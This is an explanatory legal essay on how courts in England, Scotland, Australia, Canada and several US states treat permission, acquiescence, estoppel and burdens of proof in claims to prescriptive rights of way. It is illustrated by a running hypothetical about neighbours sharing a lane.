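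Other courts have reached the same result by calling the use adverse. Tiffany took this approach, reasoning that a person who uses land under an invalid grant does not accept that the owner can stop him, so his use is "in effect adverse" however friendly it may be. In Washington's *Crescent Harbor Water Co. v. Lyseng* (1988), two men owned the land under a well and also founded the company that drew water from it. The court similarly held that where an owner confers a use as if he had legally conveyed it, the user has a claim of right and not a permission. The *Restatement* considers such explanations convoluted, with some reason, since most people would not describe the Seguras and the Duncans as adversaries. The Colorado Supreme Court also accepted the *Restatement*'s approach in *Lobato v. Taylor*.

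It is hard to prove that an owner gave more than permission. In *Reed v. Deegan*, a Washington case of 1966, a witness recalled a neighbour being told that if he put in a driveway he could use it "as long as he wished". He put in the driveway, but the court still called the arrangement permission. The words referred to his own wishes and did not mention later owners of the house.

Houston's evidence in *Williams v. Fears* was better on that point. He swore that he had paid Jesse Fears $30 for the road and that it would pass to whoever bought his farm, but he also swore that the $30 was for fencing. The trial judge found him "rather senile", and he had no written evidence, so the claim to an oral easement failed. Segura did not have this problem because the two sides had agreed the facts before trial. If Ada died and her heirs denied that she had ever said "right of way", Ben would be in much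 the same position as Houston.

### What Ben has built

The *Restatement*'s second kind of use still takes the full prescriptive period, but estoppel can take much less. A court uses estoppel to stop an owner from withdrawing a permission after the user has acted in reliance on it. Judge Nichols (2024), in *Moore, J. v. Bishop, H*, sets out the elements as Pennsylvania courts understand them. The owner must have permitted the use in circumstances suggesting that she would not revoke the permission, and the user must have changed his position in reasonable reliance on it.

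Kentucky's leading case is about a road about 250 feet long through hilly woodland. The Holbrooks owned the land and let a mine haul coal over the road from 1944 to 1949, for a royalty. In 1964 the Taylors bought three acres next door, and in 1965 they built a house there for $25,000. The Holbrooks let them bring workmen, machinery and materials up the road. The Taylors widened it, put in a culvert and laid cinders on part of it, at a cost of about $100. In 1970 the neighbours fell out over a document the Holbrooks wanted the Taylors to sign, and the Holbrooks stretched a steel cable across the road.

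In *Holbrook v. Taylor*, Justice Sternberg (1976) rejected the claim to a prescriptive easement because Kentucky required fifteen years of adverse use, and until 1965 everyone had used the road by permission. But he upheld the claim in estoppel, because the Taylors had built their home with the Holbrooks' consent, or at least their "tacit approval", and there was no other reasonable route to it. The Taylors therefore gained a right to use the road after about five years, although permitted use alone would never have given them one.

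Money spent on a house can count as well as money spent on the road to it. In the earlier Kentucky case of *McCoy v. Hoffman* (1956), public authorities had graded the road, and it was not clear that Hoffman had spent much on it. But he had spent a good deal on his house, relying on the permission to reach it. That was enough, and the permission also bound a company's successors who had bought the land when the road was visible.

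Kentucky courts do refuse such claims. Inman's *Road rights take wrong turn* (2009) reports a case in which a couple named Jones said they had bought the right to use a road across the land of a neighbour, Stamper, who had since died. Stamper had never signed a deed, so they had no written easement, and the Court of Appeals found no estoppel either. The Joneses admitted that whenever Stamper gave permission, he had said it was for "while he was living", so they could not reasonably have relied on it after his death.

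Many American courts have been less willing to help people who build in reliance on a permission. Justice Sternberg quoted an older Kentucky decision which acknowledged that, in those courts, anyone who spends money in reliance on a permission is conclusively presumed to know that the owner can revoke it, and so spends at his own risk. This rule protects kind owners and preserves the purpose of requiring a deed, which is to stop people from giving away permanent rights in conversation. But an owner who watches her neighbour pour the foundations of a house knows what he is assuming about the road, and she can easily correct him before he has spent the money.

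In the Pennsylvania case of *Zivari v. Willis* (1992), the owners complained that estoppel amounted to creating an easement by word of mouth. The court called the argument meritless. It said that the owner had given a permission, which became irrevocable once the neighbours had spent money and treated their own property differently because of it. This answer is slightly thin, since a permission that the owner cannot revoke, and that binds buyers who know of it, is very like an easement. One difference is that it lasts only as long as the nature of the permission requires. Judges also disagree about when the facts are strong enough to make a permission irrevocable. Fitzgerald (2015) dissented in *Viscarello, R. & L. v. Elliott, T., et al* because he would have held a permission to reach a hunting cabin irrevocable.

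*Moore* went further than these cases, because the owner had said nothing. Harold Bishop had owned about 471 acres of Pennsylvania woodland since 1967. A dirt road crossed his land to a smaller property where the Kristoff family grew Christmas trees and had installed a mobile home on a foundation with a septic system. At harvest time they used the road two or three times a day. Joshua and Tasha Moore bought the smaller property in 2016, after the Kristoffs told Joshua that the road had never been a problem. Bishop locked a gate across the road in 2018.

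The Moores claimed both a prescriptive easement and an easement by estoppel. A Pennsylvania statute prevents prescription over unenclosed woodland, but the trial judge held that it did not apply to estoppel. He found it "impossible to believe" that Bishop had not known of the Kristoffs' use or acquiesced in it, and that both the Kristoffs and the Moores had relied on being able to continue. The Superior Court affirmed in 2024, in an opinion that does not bind later courts.

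In *Decades of Use Give Rise to Easement in Dispute Over Road*, a law firm's note on the case, Soisson stresses how long the road had been in use. The long use was important evidence that Bishop knew about the traffic, and it made it easier to infer that he accepted it, but it did not create the right. If Bishop had expressly allowed the Kristoffs to use the road and they had put in the foundation and septic system the next summer, their estoppel claim would have been stronger than the one that succeeded. Bishop's successors objected that nobody had ever asked him for permission or spent money in reliance on it. This was a serious objection, and the appeal court addressed reliance only briefly.

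Ben's twenty years of driving along the lane with Ada's permission would not support an estoppel by themselves. But if he told her that he planned to replace his house, she let the builders' lorries through, and he had no other way in, a court in Kentucky could stop her from closing the lane the following year. She could protect herself by telling him, before the builders came, that he could use the lane only until she sold the field.

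If she had never said "of course", her best defence to prescription in many American courts would be that her silence amounted to permission. But if Ben had built the house while she watched, a Pennsylvania court that accepted this defence might also hold that estoppel prevented her from withdrawing the permission.

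## Is an owner's silence permission?

In England, Ada could not defeat Ben's claim by arguing that her silence had been permission. If she knew he was driving over her lane, could have stopped him and did nothing for twenty years, a judge would say that she had acquiesced, and acquiescence lets the right arise. Scottish, Australian and Canadian judges draw much the same line between acquiescence and permission, and have had to defend it against owners who said they kept quiet out of kindness.

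### What acquiescence consists of

In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), the Court of Appeal did not hold a doctor's silence about his neighbour's noise against him, since he could not have sued any earlier. The neighbour, a London confectioner, had been pounding ingredients in large mortars for more than twenty years when the doctor built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against the confectioner's kitchen. The doctor complained, and the confectioner claimed a prescriptive right to continue. The claim failed because the noise had not been a legal nuisance until there was a consulting room to disturb.

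Lord Justice Thesiger said in that case that prescription is based on the owner's consent or acquiescence. This is confusing at first, because consent seems to defeat a claim. An older case, *Moore v Rawson* (1824), discussed in a claimant's *Respondent's Submissions* (2026) to the High Court of Australia, helps explain it. Mr Justice Littledale said that anyone who uses a way without consent is a wrongdoer, but that after twenty years of uninterrupted use the law implies that the owner consented throughout, and presumes that he granted an easement before the use began.

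So English law infers a kind of consent from silence, but it is consent to a permanent right, which helps Ben. Ada needs to show permission that she could have withdrawn. Thesiger distinguished such permission from acquiescence, saying that if a man "temporarily licenses" what his neighbour does, the neighbour enjoys it *precario*.

*Dalton v Henry Angus & Co* (1881) was a dispute about whether a building had gained a right to support from the land next door. Mr Justice Fry, one of the judges who advised the House of Lords in the case, said that "the whole law of prescription" rested on acquiescence. For a right of way, he said, acquiescence usually involves somebody doing something on another person's land without any right to do it. The owner knows about it and has the power to prevent it, by her own act or by going to court, but she holds back for so long that the courts can reasonably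 tell her she may no longer interfere.

Ada's silence fits this description, as her "of course" would not have done.

Fry thought it "plain good sense" that a man who can stop a use, and for a long time does not, should lose that power through delay and negligence. In the same sentence he spoke of the owner's "tacit consent". Ada was negligent if she failed to look after her property, but tacit consent requires that she noticed the driving and was content to let it go on. Fry didn't need to choose between them, because she loses her power to object either way, even if she proves that she noticed and didn't mind.

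She could also lose without having noticed the use. Australian courts ask what a reasonably diligent owner protecting her interests would have discovered, so an owner who lives a hundred miles away can acquiesce in a track she has never seen if a reasonable owner would have gone and looked. The courts still use a list of requirements very like Fry's. CommBar Matters' *Laming v Jennings* describes how the Victorian Court of Appeal repeated the list in a case about a man who said that he and his predecessors had treated land once part of a block owned by the telephone company Telstra as their backyard. They had mown the grass and put up a clothesline.

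An owner's silence has no effect if she had no legal power to grant the right. In *The Kingdom Hall Trust v Davies*, included in Lester Aldridge's *Property Litigation Cases Round-up* (2026), the English Court of Appeal rejected a claim of lost modern grant because the owner was a charity, and the court would not presume a grant that the charity could not lawfully have made without a court order.

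Lord Blackburn, who also sat in *Dalton*, disagreed with Fry about acquiescence, although Lord Walker said in the House of Lords in *Beresford* that Fry's view seemed to have prevailed. *Delohery v Permanent Trustee Company of NSW* (1904) offers a respectable alternative. In that case, the High Court of Australia traced prescription back to the Roman *usucapio*, under which a person acquired property by possessing it for a fixed time. The court based the rule on the public policy that property rights should not stay uncertain for ever. If that is the real basis, Ben's twenty years of use matter more than Ada's attitude to them, and her answer that she was only being nice is even weaker.

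### If toleration were a defence

*Mills v Silver* (1991) concerned a farm that vehicles could reach only by crossing a neighbour's land. The ground was passable only in dry weather until the farm's owners laid a stone track. The trial judge rejected their claim to a right of way, partly because the earlier use had been too intermittent and partly because the neighbour had tolerated it.

Lord Justice Dillon disagreed with the judge's second conclusion. He thought there could be no rule against gaining a right through a use the owner has tolerated, because it would contradict the whole idea of prescription. A claimant succeeds by showing that the owner knew of the use and did not object. If those facts also defeated the claim, Dillon found it difficult to see how "there could ever be a prescriptive right of way". He could see how the judge had reached the conclusion, because the Court of Appeal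 had discussed tolerance in several recent decisions, and passages taken out of context and added together might well suggest such a rule.

When Ada sees Ben on the lane, she can object, agree or do nothing. If she objects and he carries on, lawyers will say that he used force. If she agrees, he has permission. A right of way can't rest on either, so if it also can't rest on her doing nothing, Ben can't succeed against an owner who saw him using the lane.

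Dillon's argument leaves a small gap, since a claimant might still succeed against an owner who should have noticed him but didn't. A court could in theory accept toleration as a defence and confine prescription to those cases. But it would be odd for an owner to lose control of a lane because she never visited her field, when she would have kept it by watching the traffic for twenty years. Every owner who came to court would also have good reason to swear that she had seen everything. These problems make Dillon's conclusion hard to avoid, despite the gap in his argument.

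Dillon also said that a use is not *precario* just because the owner could ask a court to stop it. Mr Justice Farwell had defined "precarious" in *Burrows v Lang* as depending on the will of another person, and for nineteen years Ben's driving does depend on Ada's will, because she could sue whenever she liked. But the same is true of any trespasser, who can continue only until the owner sues him.

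The decisions in which judges said that toleration defeated a claim began in 1967, with a case claiming that the inhabitants of County Durham had a right to take coal from the seashore. Lord Justice Stocker thought the earlier judges had used "toleration" in a very limited way. Either the use of the land had been casual or trivial, or there was evidence of some real consent, so the question of acquiescence never arose. Ada might, for example, tolerate casual use by a boy who occasionally climbs over her fence to fetch a football, and no one would expect her to object formally.

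In *Sunningwell*, Lord Hoffmann kept the rule that a use can be too slight to call for an answer from the owner. But the House of Lords held that the owner's toleration of the villagers' games and dog-walking did not prevent their use from being as of right. An owner can therefore argue that the use was too slight, but she can't rely on having tolerated a substantial one.

### Mown grass and wooden benches

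In *Beresford*, the trial judge and the Court of Appeal accepted the argument that mowing the grass and providing seating amounted to permission, but all five Law Lords rejected it. Sunderland City Council's committee had agreed with a report that hardly anyone could have imagined the sports ground was anything but a public recreation area.

Lord Bingham pointed out that the mowing was consistent with either side's case. If local people already had a legal right to play on the land, one would expect the council to cut the grass and provide seating, so doing so could hardly prove that people came only because the council let them.

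Lord Walker objected that the council was asking the court to invent a licence. The law of prescription already contained one unavoidable fiction, the presumed grant, and he thought that adding another would make this part of the law incoherent. He compared the argument with an old rule under which judges treated a dangerous attraction on land as an implied invitation, although the landowner had invited nobody, so that they could compensate a child who had strayed in and been hurt.

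Lord Walker thought that charging for entry or occasionally closing the ground would have been different from mowing the grass, because such acts "have an impact on members of the public" and show them that they need the owner's permission. Mowing does not show visitors whether the owner could make them leave.

Encouraging people to use land may even help them acquire a right over it. In *Cumbernauld and Kilsyth District Council v Dollar Land* (1993), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, the development corporation that originally owned a raised walkway across the centre of a new town had encouraged people to use it. A company that later bought the walkway argued that nobody can use land as of right unless the use conflicts with the owner's interests. Lord Jauncey found no authority for this. He said that if an owner can create a right by acquiescing, "encouragement can even more readily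 be said to have the same consequences".

His reasoning makes sense if what matters is how the owner's conduct looks to the people crossing. Her silence gives them no sign that she might one day stop them, and encouragement suggests that she won't. So if Ada offers to widen the lane to help Ben, and says nothing about who owns it, she probably strengthens his case.

In *Beresford*, Lord Scott reached the same result as the other Law Lords for different reasons. He thought that the owners had impliedly consented, and that the people on the grass were "certainly not trespassers". But nothing suggested that the consent was temporary. The owners were public bodies providing recreation, and local people had every reason to think that they could go on using the ground permanently. His approach is harder to apply to private land, because a court would have to decide both whether the owner had consented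 by conduct and how long the owner had meant the consent to last. The other Law Lords would ask only whether the owner had communicated a permission.

*Beresford* no longer has much authority for land like the sports ground. Lord Scott said at the time that he was uneasy about the conclusion, because the statutes on public open space might support the opposite one. Lord Walker also had "mixed feelings", since the residents had probably stopped a building project by a route that bypassed the normal planning controls. In *Barkas* (2014), the Supreme Court said that courts should no longer rely on the decision, because people who use land that a council provides for public recreation already have a right to be there, so they are not behaving *as if* they had one. This criticism doesn't affect the distinction between acquiescence and permission, and it doesn't apply to Ada's lane, because nobody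 has a statutory right to drive up it.

### Good nature in Scotland

In 1851 the Scottish judge Lord Cockburn complained about lawyers who cited English cases in Edinburgh. He wished they would copy the English, who did not refer to foreign systems "the very language of which they do not comprehend". Lord Rodger, also a Scot, recalled this complaint in *Beresford* before citing Scottish cases to an English court. He then explained that the language really could mislead.

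English judges tend to use "tolerance" to mean acquiescence, while Scottish judges have tended to use it to mean permission, and as a translation of *precarium*. Lord President Inglis wrote in 1881 that "a precarious possession is a possession by tolerance merely". The Scottish usage is natural enough, since an owner who reluctantly decides to let people cross until further notice can be said to tolerate them. A Scottish judge who says that tolerance defeats a claim may therefore fully agree with an English judge who says that it doesn't.

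In 1937 the Marquis of Bute relied unsuccessfully on tolerance in the Scottish sense. For about seventy years the public had used a track over his land on the Isle of Bute to get from the road to the shore, where they bathed. He tried to stop a bus company from bringing large numbers of trippers to the start of the track, and said that he and his predecessors had merely tolerated the walkers. Lord President Normand asked whether people had used the track about as much, and in about the same way, as they would have used an undisputed right of way, given the local population. If they had, a court would attribute the owner's long inactivity not to tolerance but to his having acquiesced, or having known that he could not successfully dispute the public's right.

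Lord President Hope applied the same approach to the walkway in *Cumbernauld*. He contrasted the people who used it every day to get between parts of the town with hill walkers who occasionally follow a path through the countryside. An owner who sees regular use like the townspeople's cannot stand by and later ask that "his inaction be ascribed to his good nature or to tolerance". If he wants to claim that people cross with his permission, he must do something to let them know.

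These cases were about public paths, where the number of users matters more than it does between two neighbours, but the point about good nature also applies to Ada. Suppose she tells the court that she let Ben drive past because she liked him. Even if that is true, Ben could not have known it, and a neighbour who was indifferent or hated rows would have behaved in the same way. English law already ignores what Ben privately believed about his rights, so it would be odd to decide the case on Ada's private feelings of generosity.

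### What neighbours say to each other

Neighbours who share a road for decades have usually talked about it. In *Maloney v Putu Pty Ltd* (2023), the Supreme Court of New South Wales had to decide what two conversations about a road meant. The road was the only practical vehicle access to Portland Head Farm at Ebenezer. The law firm baron + associates reports that the family had used it continuously since at least 1963, as had their employees, suppliers and other visitors, including the emergency services. The defendant relied on conversations in 1978 and 1979 in which the landowner allegedly gave the plaintiff's father permission to keep using the road.

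Any permission from the owner would have weakened the farm's claim, because it came about fifteen years after the earliest proven use, before a twenty-year period had run. The court found that the evidence fitted neighbourly cooperation and tolerance better than a revocable licence. The plaintiff had consistently claimed a right to use the road, and the farm had paid to maintain it. All sorts of people had driven along it without restriction, and later owners knew this but made no serious attempt to control them. The court held that the plaintiff had a prescriptive easement.

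This decision extends the English distinction considerably. On the defendant's account, somebody had spoken about the farmer's use and agreed that it could continue, much like Ada's "of course". But people also talk this way about arrangements that neither of them thinks they can end. If Ben says he will be bringing a trailer up on Saturday and Ada says "that's fine", she may be giving permission, or she may just be telling him that Saturday suits her. Forty-odd years later, a court will look at how everybody behaved before and after the conversation. Here, the farm had long paid for the road and come and gone freely, which made it easier to read the owner's words as courtesy.

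An English tribunal dealt with a similar conversation in a village dispute, reported in Estates Gazette's *Savill and another v Elkesley Parish Council and others*. The claimants bought their house in 1978 and for more than forty years walked through a gap in their fence and along the edge of the village hall's land to reach the hall and the playing fields. The hall's trustees eventually put a fence panel behind the claimants' gate and argued that the claimants had had permission. One claimant agreed that he had once talked about the gap with a managing trustee.

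The tribunal held that permission requires a positive act by the owner, and it found none. The two men had discussed the gap as neighbours might, and nobody had mentioned permission. The trustee had no authority to give it anyway. The claimants had no particular legal theory about the path and used it because it was convenient, which the tribunal said was the nature of a prescriptive right.

Ontario courts draw the same distinction, but claimants don't always succeed. Gardiner Roberts' *Neighbourly Accommodation Is Not A Legal Right* (2026) describes *Anghelescu v. Hunter*, in which a farmer owned two farms near Harrowsmith that her family had worked since the early twentieth century. Another family had owned the land between the two farms since the 1870s. Each year her family drove the dairy herd along a lane across that land, out to graze in spring or early summer and home in the fall.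 They also took machinery and hay over it. New owners bought the land in February 2024 and soon told her to stop. They said that the two families had simply been accommodating each other, as farmers do.

The judge dismissed her claim because she had shown neither that the lane was reasonably necessary to her farm nor that there had been long, continuous use without permission. In *Maloney*, vehicles used the Ebenezer road all year round for everything the farm needed. When families have farmed side by side for generations, a herd that crosses twice a year looks much more like an arrangement. Permission can't explain the whole difference between the cases, though, because her claim also failed on necessity.

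### Whose silence?

If acquiescence is a failure to object, it seems to matter which owner failed to object. A dispute at Sorrento, Victoria, raised this question because the land changed owners eighteen months before the twenty-year period ended.

Delma Valmorbida and her late husband bought 33 Ivanhoe Street in October 1996. They reached it over a strip of land called Stevens Court, which looks like a small street but belongs to the property next door. One company owned that property until April 2015, when it passed to another. The second company first tried to interfere with the Valmorbidas' use of the strip in 2018, when they had been using it for more than twenty years. The present owners bought the property in 2021 and denied that Delma Valmorbida had any right of way. She won at trial in 2023 and again in the Victorian Court of Appeal in 2025.

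In the *Appellants' Submissions* (2026) to the High Court of Australia, the owners start from Fry's statement that prescription rests on acquiescence, and argue that a landowner should answer only for her own acquiescence. The company that bought the strip in 2015 had acquiesced for eighteen months, but if the Court of Appeal is right, the result would have been the same had it owned the strip for a single day. It might not have known what its predecessor had tolerated, and the use might not have been apparent from looking at the land. The owners add that a previous owner's permission has no effect on a new owner who has not renewed it, so his silence, which is less than permission, should have no effect either.

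Valmorbida's lawyers reply that acquiescence is only a label for the facts that give rise to the right. If one person owns the land for the full twenty years and then sells it, the buyer takes it subject to the easement even though he never acquiesced in anything. The rule must therefore rest on more than the current owner's acquiescence. The lawyers rely on Professor Butt, an Australian property lawyer, who wrote in 2004 that the question is whether reasonably careful owners, "whoever they are", would have known of the use and could have stopped it. The company that bought in 2015 could have stopped the Valmorbidas as easily as its predecessor.

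The reply is persuasive, though the example of the later buyer is weaker than it seems. After twenty years' use there is an easement, and a buyer takes the land subject to it. Before then, as both sides accept, the user has no interest in the land. The better point is that the 2015 buyer still had eighteen months to object. The trial judge found that the man who controlled the buyer knew, or should have known, that the occupiers of number 33 might well have an easement from long use.

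The owners' rule would also be easy to exploit. Ada could wait until Ben's nineteenth year, then transfer the field to her own company to restart the twenty years. The High Court of Australia's case page, *A.C.N. 652 661 955 Pty Ltd & Ors v. Valmorbida* (2026), lists the hearing for 15 October 2026. The appeal raises a separate question about Victoria's land register, so the owners could win without persuading the judges about acquiescence.

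### The price of saying nothing

Owners have a serious complaint that this rule seems to penalise kindness and to discourage it in anyone who hears about the rule. Ada let Ben use her lane for free for twenty years because she was a decent neighbour, and as a result she has lost the legal power to close it. She would still have that power if she had put a chain across the lane in the first week.

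An owner who says nothing can also lose the use of part of her land for more than half the year. VWV's *Parking And Storage Rights* (2026) describes *Stenner v Teignbridge District Council*, in which a man who hired out boats at Teignmouth had stored and repaired up to six of them on a corner of the council's car park every winter since 1982. The lower tribunals held that this could not be an easement because it left the council with no reasonable use of the corner between October and May. The UK Supreme Court unanimously decided that it could be, because he had never claimed exclusive possession.

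English judges answer that Ada had another option besides putting up a chain or staying silent. She could have said "you're welcome to use it for now", and Ben would have gone on driving as before without gaining a right. Lord Walker thought that treating silence as permission would "reward inactivity", since the owner would change the legal character of the use by doing nothing. Under the rule he defended, a kind owner loses nothing if she tells her neighbour that she is doing him a favour.

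Ada can fairly say she didn't know she had to tell Ben that he was driving past her house with her permission. Most people have never heard of prescription, and it is a little awkward to say this to a friend unprompted, because he may wonder what he has done wrong. But only Ada can tell Ben what she is thinking. She has twenty years to do it, and she doesn't need a lawyer or special wording.

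## Who must prove permission when nobody remembers?

Many neighbours go to court after the people who began an arrangement have died or moved away. Suppose Ada's nephew has inherited the field and Cara now lives in Ben's old house. Photographs show cars on the lane for forty years, but neither Cara nor the nephew knows whether Ben ever asked to use it or, if he did, what Ada said. A judge still has to decide the case, so one of them will lose because of the missing evidence.

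The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *O'Dell v. Stegall* (2010) shows how large the gap in the evidence can be. In 2006 Michael O'Dell bought a house that had been a German Baptist Brethren church, and he claimed a right to use the gravel lane beside it. Witnesses testified that for decades before 1999 churchgoers had driven along the lane at least twice a week to reach a car park behind the building, but the testimony did not show whether they had permission or were trespassing. Neither side had tried to find out who owned the lane.

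### Two burdens

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two things. A party with the burden of production must offer enough evidence for a reasonable judge or jury to find in his favour, or he loses the point at once. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge or jury, and he loses if they are still undecided at the end.

Many American courts require the claimant to prove a prescriptive easement by "clear and convincing" evidence, which the West Virginia court defined as proof that produces "a firm belief or conviction". This is a higher standard than in most civil disputes, where a party need only show that their account is more likely than not, but a lower one than a criminal conviction requires.

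A presumption can shift the burden of production, the burden of persuasion, or both. Suppose the court presumes that Ben had no permission, and the nephew then finds an entry in Ada's diary that reads "Spoke to Ben about the lane. Fine." If the presumption shifted only the burden of production, the diary may be enough to remove the presumption, and Cara must then persuade the judge that Ben's use was adverse. If it shifted the burden of persuasion too, the nephew must persuade the judge that "fine" meant permission. A judge who can't decide what Ada meant would find for the nephew in the first case and for Cara in the second.

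Courts do not always make clear which burden they are shifting. In *O'Dell* the judges admitted that their earlier decisions had never settled whether an owner rebutting a presumption of adverse use needed clear and convincing proof, a preponderance of the evidence, or just enough evidence to raise the issue.

These distinctions matter less when neither side has any evidence about permission, because the party against whom the court presumes will lose.

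### Presuming that there was no permission

By the usual account, most American courts presume that use was adverse. *Balancing Interests*, a 2015 comment in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, explains that once the claimant proves open and uninterrupted use for the whole prescriptive period, the burden shifts to the owner to show that she had allowed it. The comment cites *Svoboda v. Johnson*, a 1979 Nebraska decision, as an example.

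The presumption reflects the ordinary law of trespass. People generally have no right to drive over a stranger's land, so when somebody does it openly for years and nobody can say why, a court has some reason to think he did it without permission. The presumption also spares Cara from having to prove that Ada never gave permission at any time in forty years.

But the nephew must now prove that a conversation took place between two people who may both be dead. *Balancing Interests* describes this as a "difficult position" for an owner. It is hardest on the most generous owners, because those who let a neighbour use a road for free, with only a spoken agreement, have no rent receipts or other record to show a court.

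### West Virginia drops the presumption

For much of the twentieth century, West Virginia's judges presumed that a claimant's use of land was adverse. They also said that a claimant must prove every element of a prescriptive easement, including adversity, by clear and convincing evidence. These rules conflict, because the presumption let a claimant establish adversity without offering any evidence of it, just by showing that he had used the land for ten years.

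In *O'Dell*, Justice Ketchum acknowledged that the court had never tried to explain this, and the court overruled the cases that had presumed adversity. The claimant must now prove that his use was wrongful, that he had neither express nor implied permission, and that the owner could have sued to stop him. If he fails to prove any element, his claim fails.

Ketchum thought prescription had made more sense when owners held vast tracts they never visited. Lord Fairfax inherited 5.28 million acres of what is now Virginia and West Virginia in 1719 and did not set foot there until about 1735. Ketchum wrote that in a crowded modern state, the doctrine rewards a trespasser and "discourages neighborly conduct". He mentioned that some scholars want to abolish it, but declined to consider abolition because neither party had raised it.

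A jury had given O'Dell an easement and $10,000 in damages against the neighbours who had tried to keep him off the lane, but the court took away both. Under the old presumption, he could have relied on the churchgoers' decades of driving unless somebody proved that they had permission, but under the new rule the lack of evidence about permission counted against him.

A claimant in West Virginia can still prove adversity by what people did and said, but the court treats an uncommunicated state of mind as irrelevant. So Cara would need evidence such as an old neighbour's memory of Ben telling Ada that the lane was his way in and she couldn't close it. Casual use will rarely produce such evidence. In a later case, published by the West Virginia Judiciary, Mrs D'Amico had occasionally used an undefined strip of her neighbour's land. The trial judge decided that the neighbour had allowed it "in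 a neighborly way", and the claim failed. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia repeated the *O'Dell* burden in 2020.

### Alabama and the absent owner

Alabama's judges go further than West Virginia's and presume that anyone who uses a road over another person's land has permission. In *Riley v. Boles* (2024), the Supreme Court of Alabama applied this presumption in favour of an owner who seems not to have known that anyone was using his road.

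John Riley had lived in California since 1960 and visited his 25 acres in Autauga County about every two years. Thomas Edmondson, a duck hunter, said he had driven over an old road there since the mid-1990s to reach the hunting land behind it. In 2016 Edmondson wrote to Riley proposing an agreement about the road, and Riley never answered. The same year Riley found that Edmondson had bulldozed parts of his property and destroyed several trees, and told him to keep off. Edmondson's friend Kenneth Boles bought the hunting land in 2021 and later claimed a prescriptive easement over the road.

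Boles won at trial and lost on appeal. The court presumed that Edmondson had used the road by permission until 2016, so those years did not count towards the twenty that Alabama requires. (Boles would have lost anyway. He had used the road only since 2021, and he couldn't add Edmondson's years to his own because Edmondson had never owned the hunting land. They were just friends who hunted together.)

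If Riley did not know about Edmondson before 2016, he can't have given him permission in any ordinary sense. The presumption is therefore a rule about who loses when there is no proof, not just a guess at what the two men had agreed. In Alabama the claimant loses, even if permission is one of the less likely explanations for what happened.

The court recognises an exception. In *Belcher v. Belcher* (1969) it held that where a road is the only way for vehicles to reach the claimant's property, the road's owner is presumed to know that the use is adverse. Edmondson could not rely on this, because until 2016 he had more often used a road on the land next door, whose owners then had him arrested for trespassing. But if the lane is the only way Ben can get a car to his house, Alabama's presumption may not protect Ada.

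### Evidence from an owner who objects

A claimant can also defeat Alabama's presumption by showing that the owner didn't want him there. Richter (2016), in *prescriptive easement*, reports an Alabama appeal in which the Bennett family had used a roadway for more than twenty years without express permission, despite signs on it warning against trespassing. The trial judge found that this overcame the presumption, and the appeal court upheld the finding. The signs made it difficult to argue that the Bennetts were there by invitation.

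Chains can have the same effect. In the Missouri case of *Trustees of Forestgreen Estates, 4th Addition v. Minton* (1974), which *Balancing Interests* criticises, the owners put a chain and barricades across a road. The claimants almost immediately moved them and drove on. The court said this strengthened the claimants' case because it showed they were not relying on anybody's permission.

An English court would probably have treated the same conduct as force. American courts are more willing to accept it as proof of adversity, so an owner in Missouri who half-heartedly blocks her lane may end up worse off than if she had done nothing. In West Virginia, protests and threats that the user ignores do not interrupt the ten-year period, but any act that makes him stop does, "no matter how brief" the pause. Ada's chain would therefore help her there if it made Ben turn back, even for one day.

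### North Carolina and the mistaken neighbour

North Carolina also presumes permission, but its courts require much less evidence to rebut the presumption. The leading recent decision, *Hinman v. Cornett* (2024), was about adverse possession, although the state Supreme Court relied on its earlier easement cases.

Wade and Teresa Cornett had lived in Rural Hall since 1983. Their deed showed a thirty-foot-wide right of way over the edge of the neighbouring land. The Cornetts believed they owned this strip. Over the years they put up a fence and part of a carport on it, laid drainage pipes, and planted a garden and crepe myrtle trees. William and Joanne Hinman bought the neighbouring land in 2019, had it surveyed, and demanded that the Cornetts take everything down. The trial judge ruled for the Hinmans without a trial.

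The Supreme Court held that a jury should hear the Cornetts' claim. It presumed that anyone using another person's land has permission, but said that a claimant can rebut this with "some evidence" to the contrary. The Cornetts had enough evidence because they had mistakenly believed that the land was theirs, had made permanent improvements to it, and testified that nobody had ever complained. Singer, in Harvard Law School's *Is land use presumptively permissive or nonpermissive*, finds it confusing that the court presumed permission and then let a mistake rebut it.

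Mr Cornett said in his deposition that the previous neighbour, Bennie Church, "was fine with" the Cornetts using the driveway. A dissenting judge in the lower court thought this established permission. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Church's failure to object did not necessarily mean he had consented. He might have believed, as the Cornetts did, that they owned the land.

For easements, the court relied on *Potts v. Burnette* (1981), where the claimants had smoothed, graded and gravelled a road over their neighbour's land. Nobody had asked for or given permission, and plenty of evidence showed that the claimants thought they were using the road as of right. The court held that this was enough to rebut the presumption. So if Cara can show that Ben used to spread gravel on the lane because he believed he was entitled to drive there, she has a good chance of getting her case to a jury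 in North Carolina, though the same private belief would not help her in West Virginia.

*Hinman* decided only whether the Cornetts had enough evidence for a jury to consider. They did not yet have to persuade anyone, and a jury could still find that Church had given permission. Even so, the case shows that the name of a presumption is a poor guide to how hard it is to overcome. A claimant who relies on a little gravel and a sincere mistake may get further in North Carolina, which presumes permission, than in West Virginia, which presumes nothing.

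### What most courts actually do

These states may be less exceptional than they seem. Lovett examined cases from all fifty states and found that the "vast majority" of courts start by presuming adverse use, but presume permission instead in a number of special circumstances. Leading treatise writers, he explains, have for years described a simpler split, in which courts generally presume adverse use and a minority presume permission.

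Some of these counter-presumptions apply when the land is wild forest or the neighbours share a road that was already there. Many judges will also infer permission between neighbours or relatives who are on friendly terms. Even if Cara's state presumes adverse use, the presumption may therefore not apply to her lane.

Lovett wants the American Law Institute to adopt this mixed approach, which he calls the "Presumption of Adverse Use with Specialized Exceptions", or PAUSE, in its *Restatement (Fourth) of Property*. He argues that it describes what courts already do. He also thinks it suits the aims of the drafters, who want property rules that are fairly uniform from place to place but leave room for context and local custom.

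*Balancing Interests* had recommended nearly the opposite to the same drafters in 2015. It proposed that every court should presume permission, and that even a claimant who proved adversity should have to either show that he reasonably needed the easement or pay the owner its market value.

Lovett's proposal has the advantage that judges would have to change less. But its effect would depend heavily on how broadly the drafters wrote the exceptions for special circumstances. Most people who claim a right of way are neighbours of the owner, and many of them use a road that was there before they arrived. If the exceptions cover all such people, courts will presume permission in most of the cases they hear, even though the general rule is to presume adversity.

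### Wild land

Courts in several states presume permission when the claimant has crossed land that is wild, unenclosed or unimproved. The owner of a large forest has little reason to stop people driving through it. They do no damage, she may never see them, and a fence would cost more than it was worth. These courts therefore assume that an owner who leaves such land open doesn't mind people crossing it.

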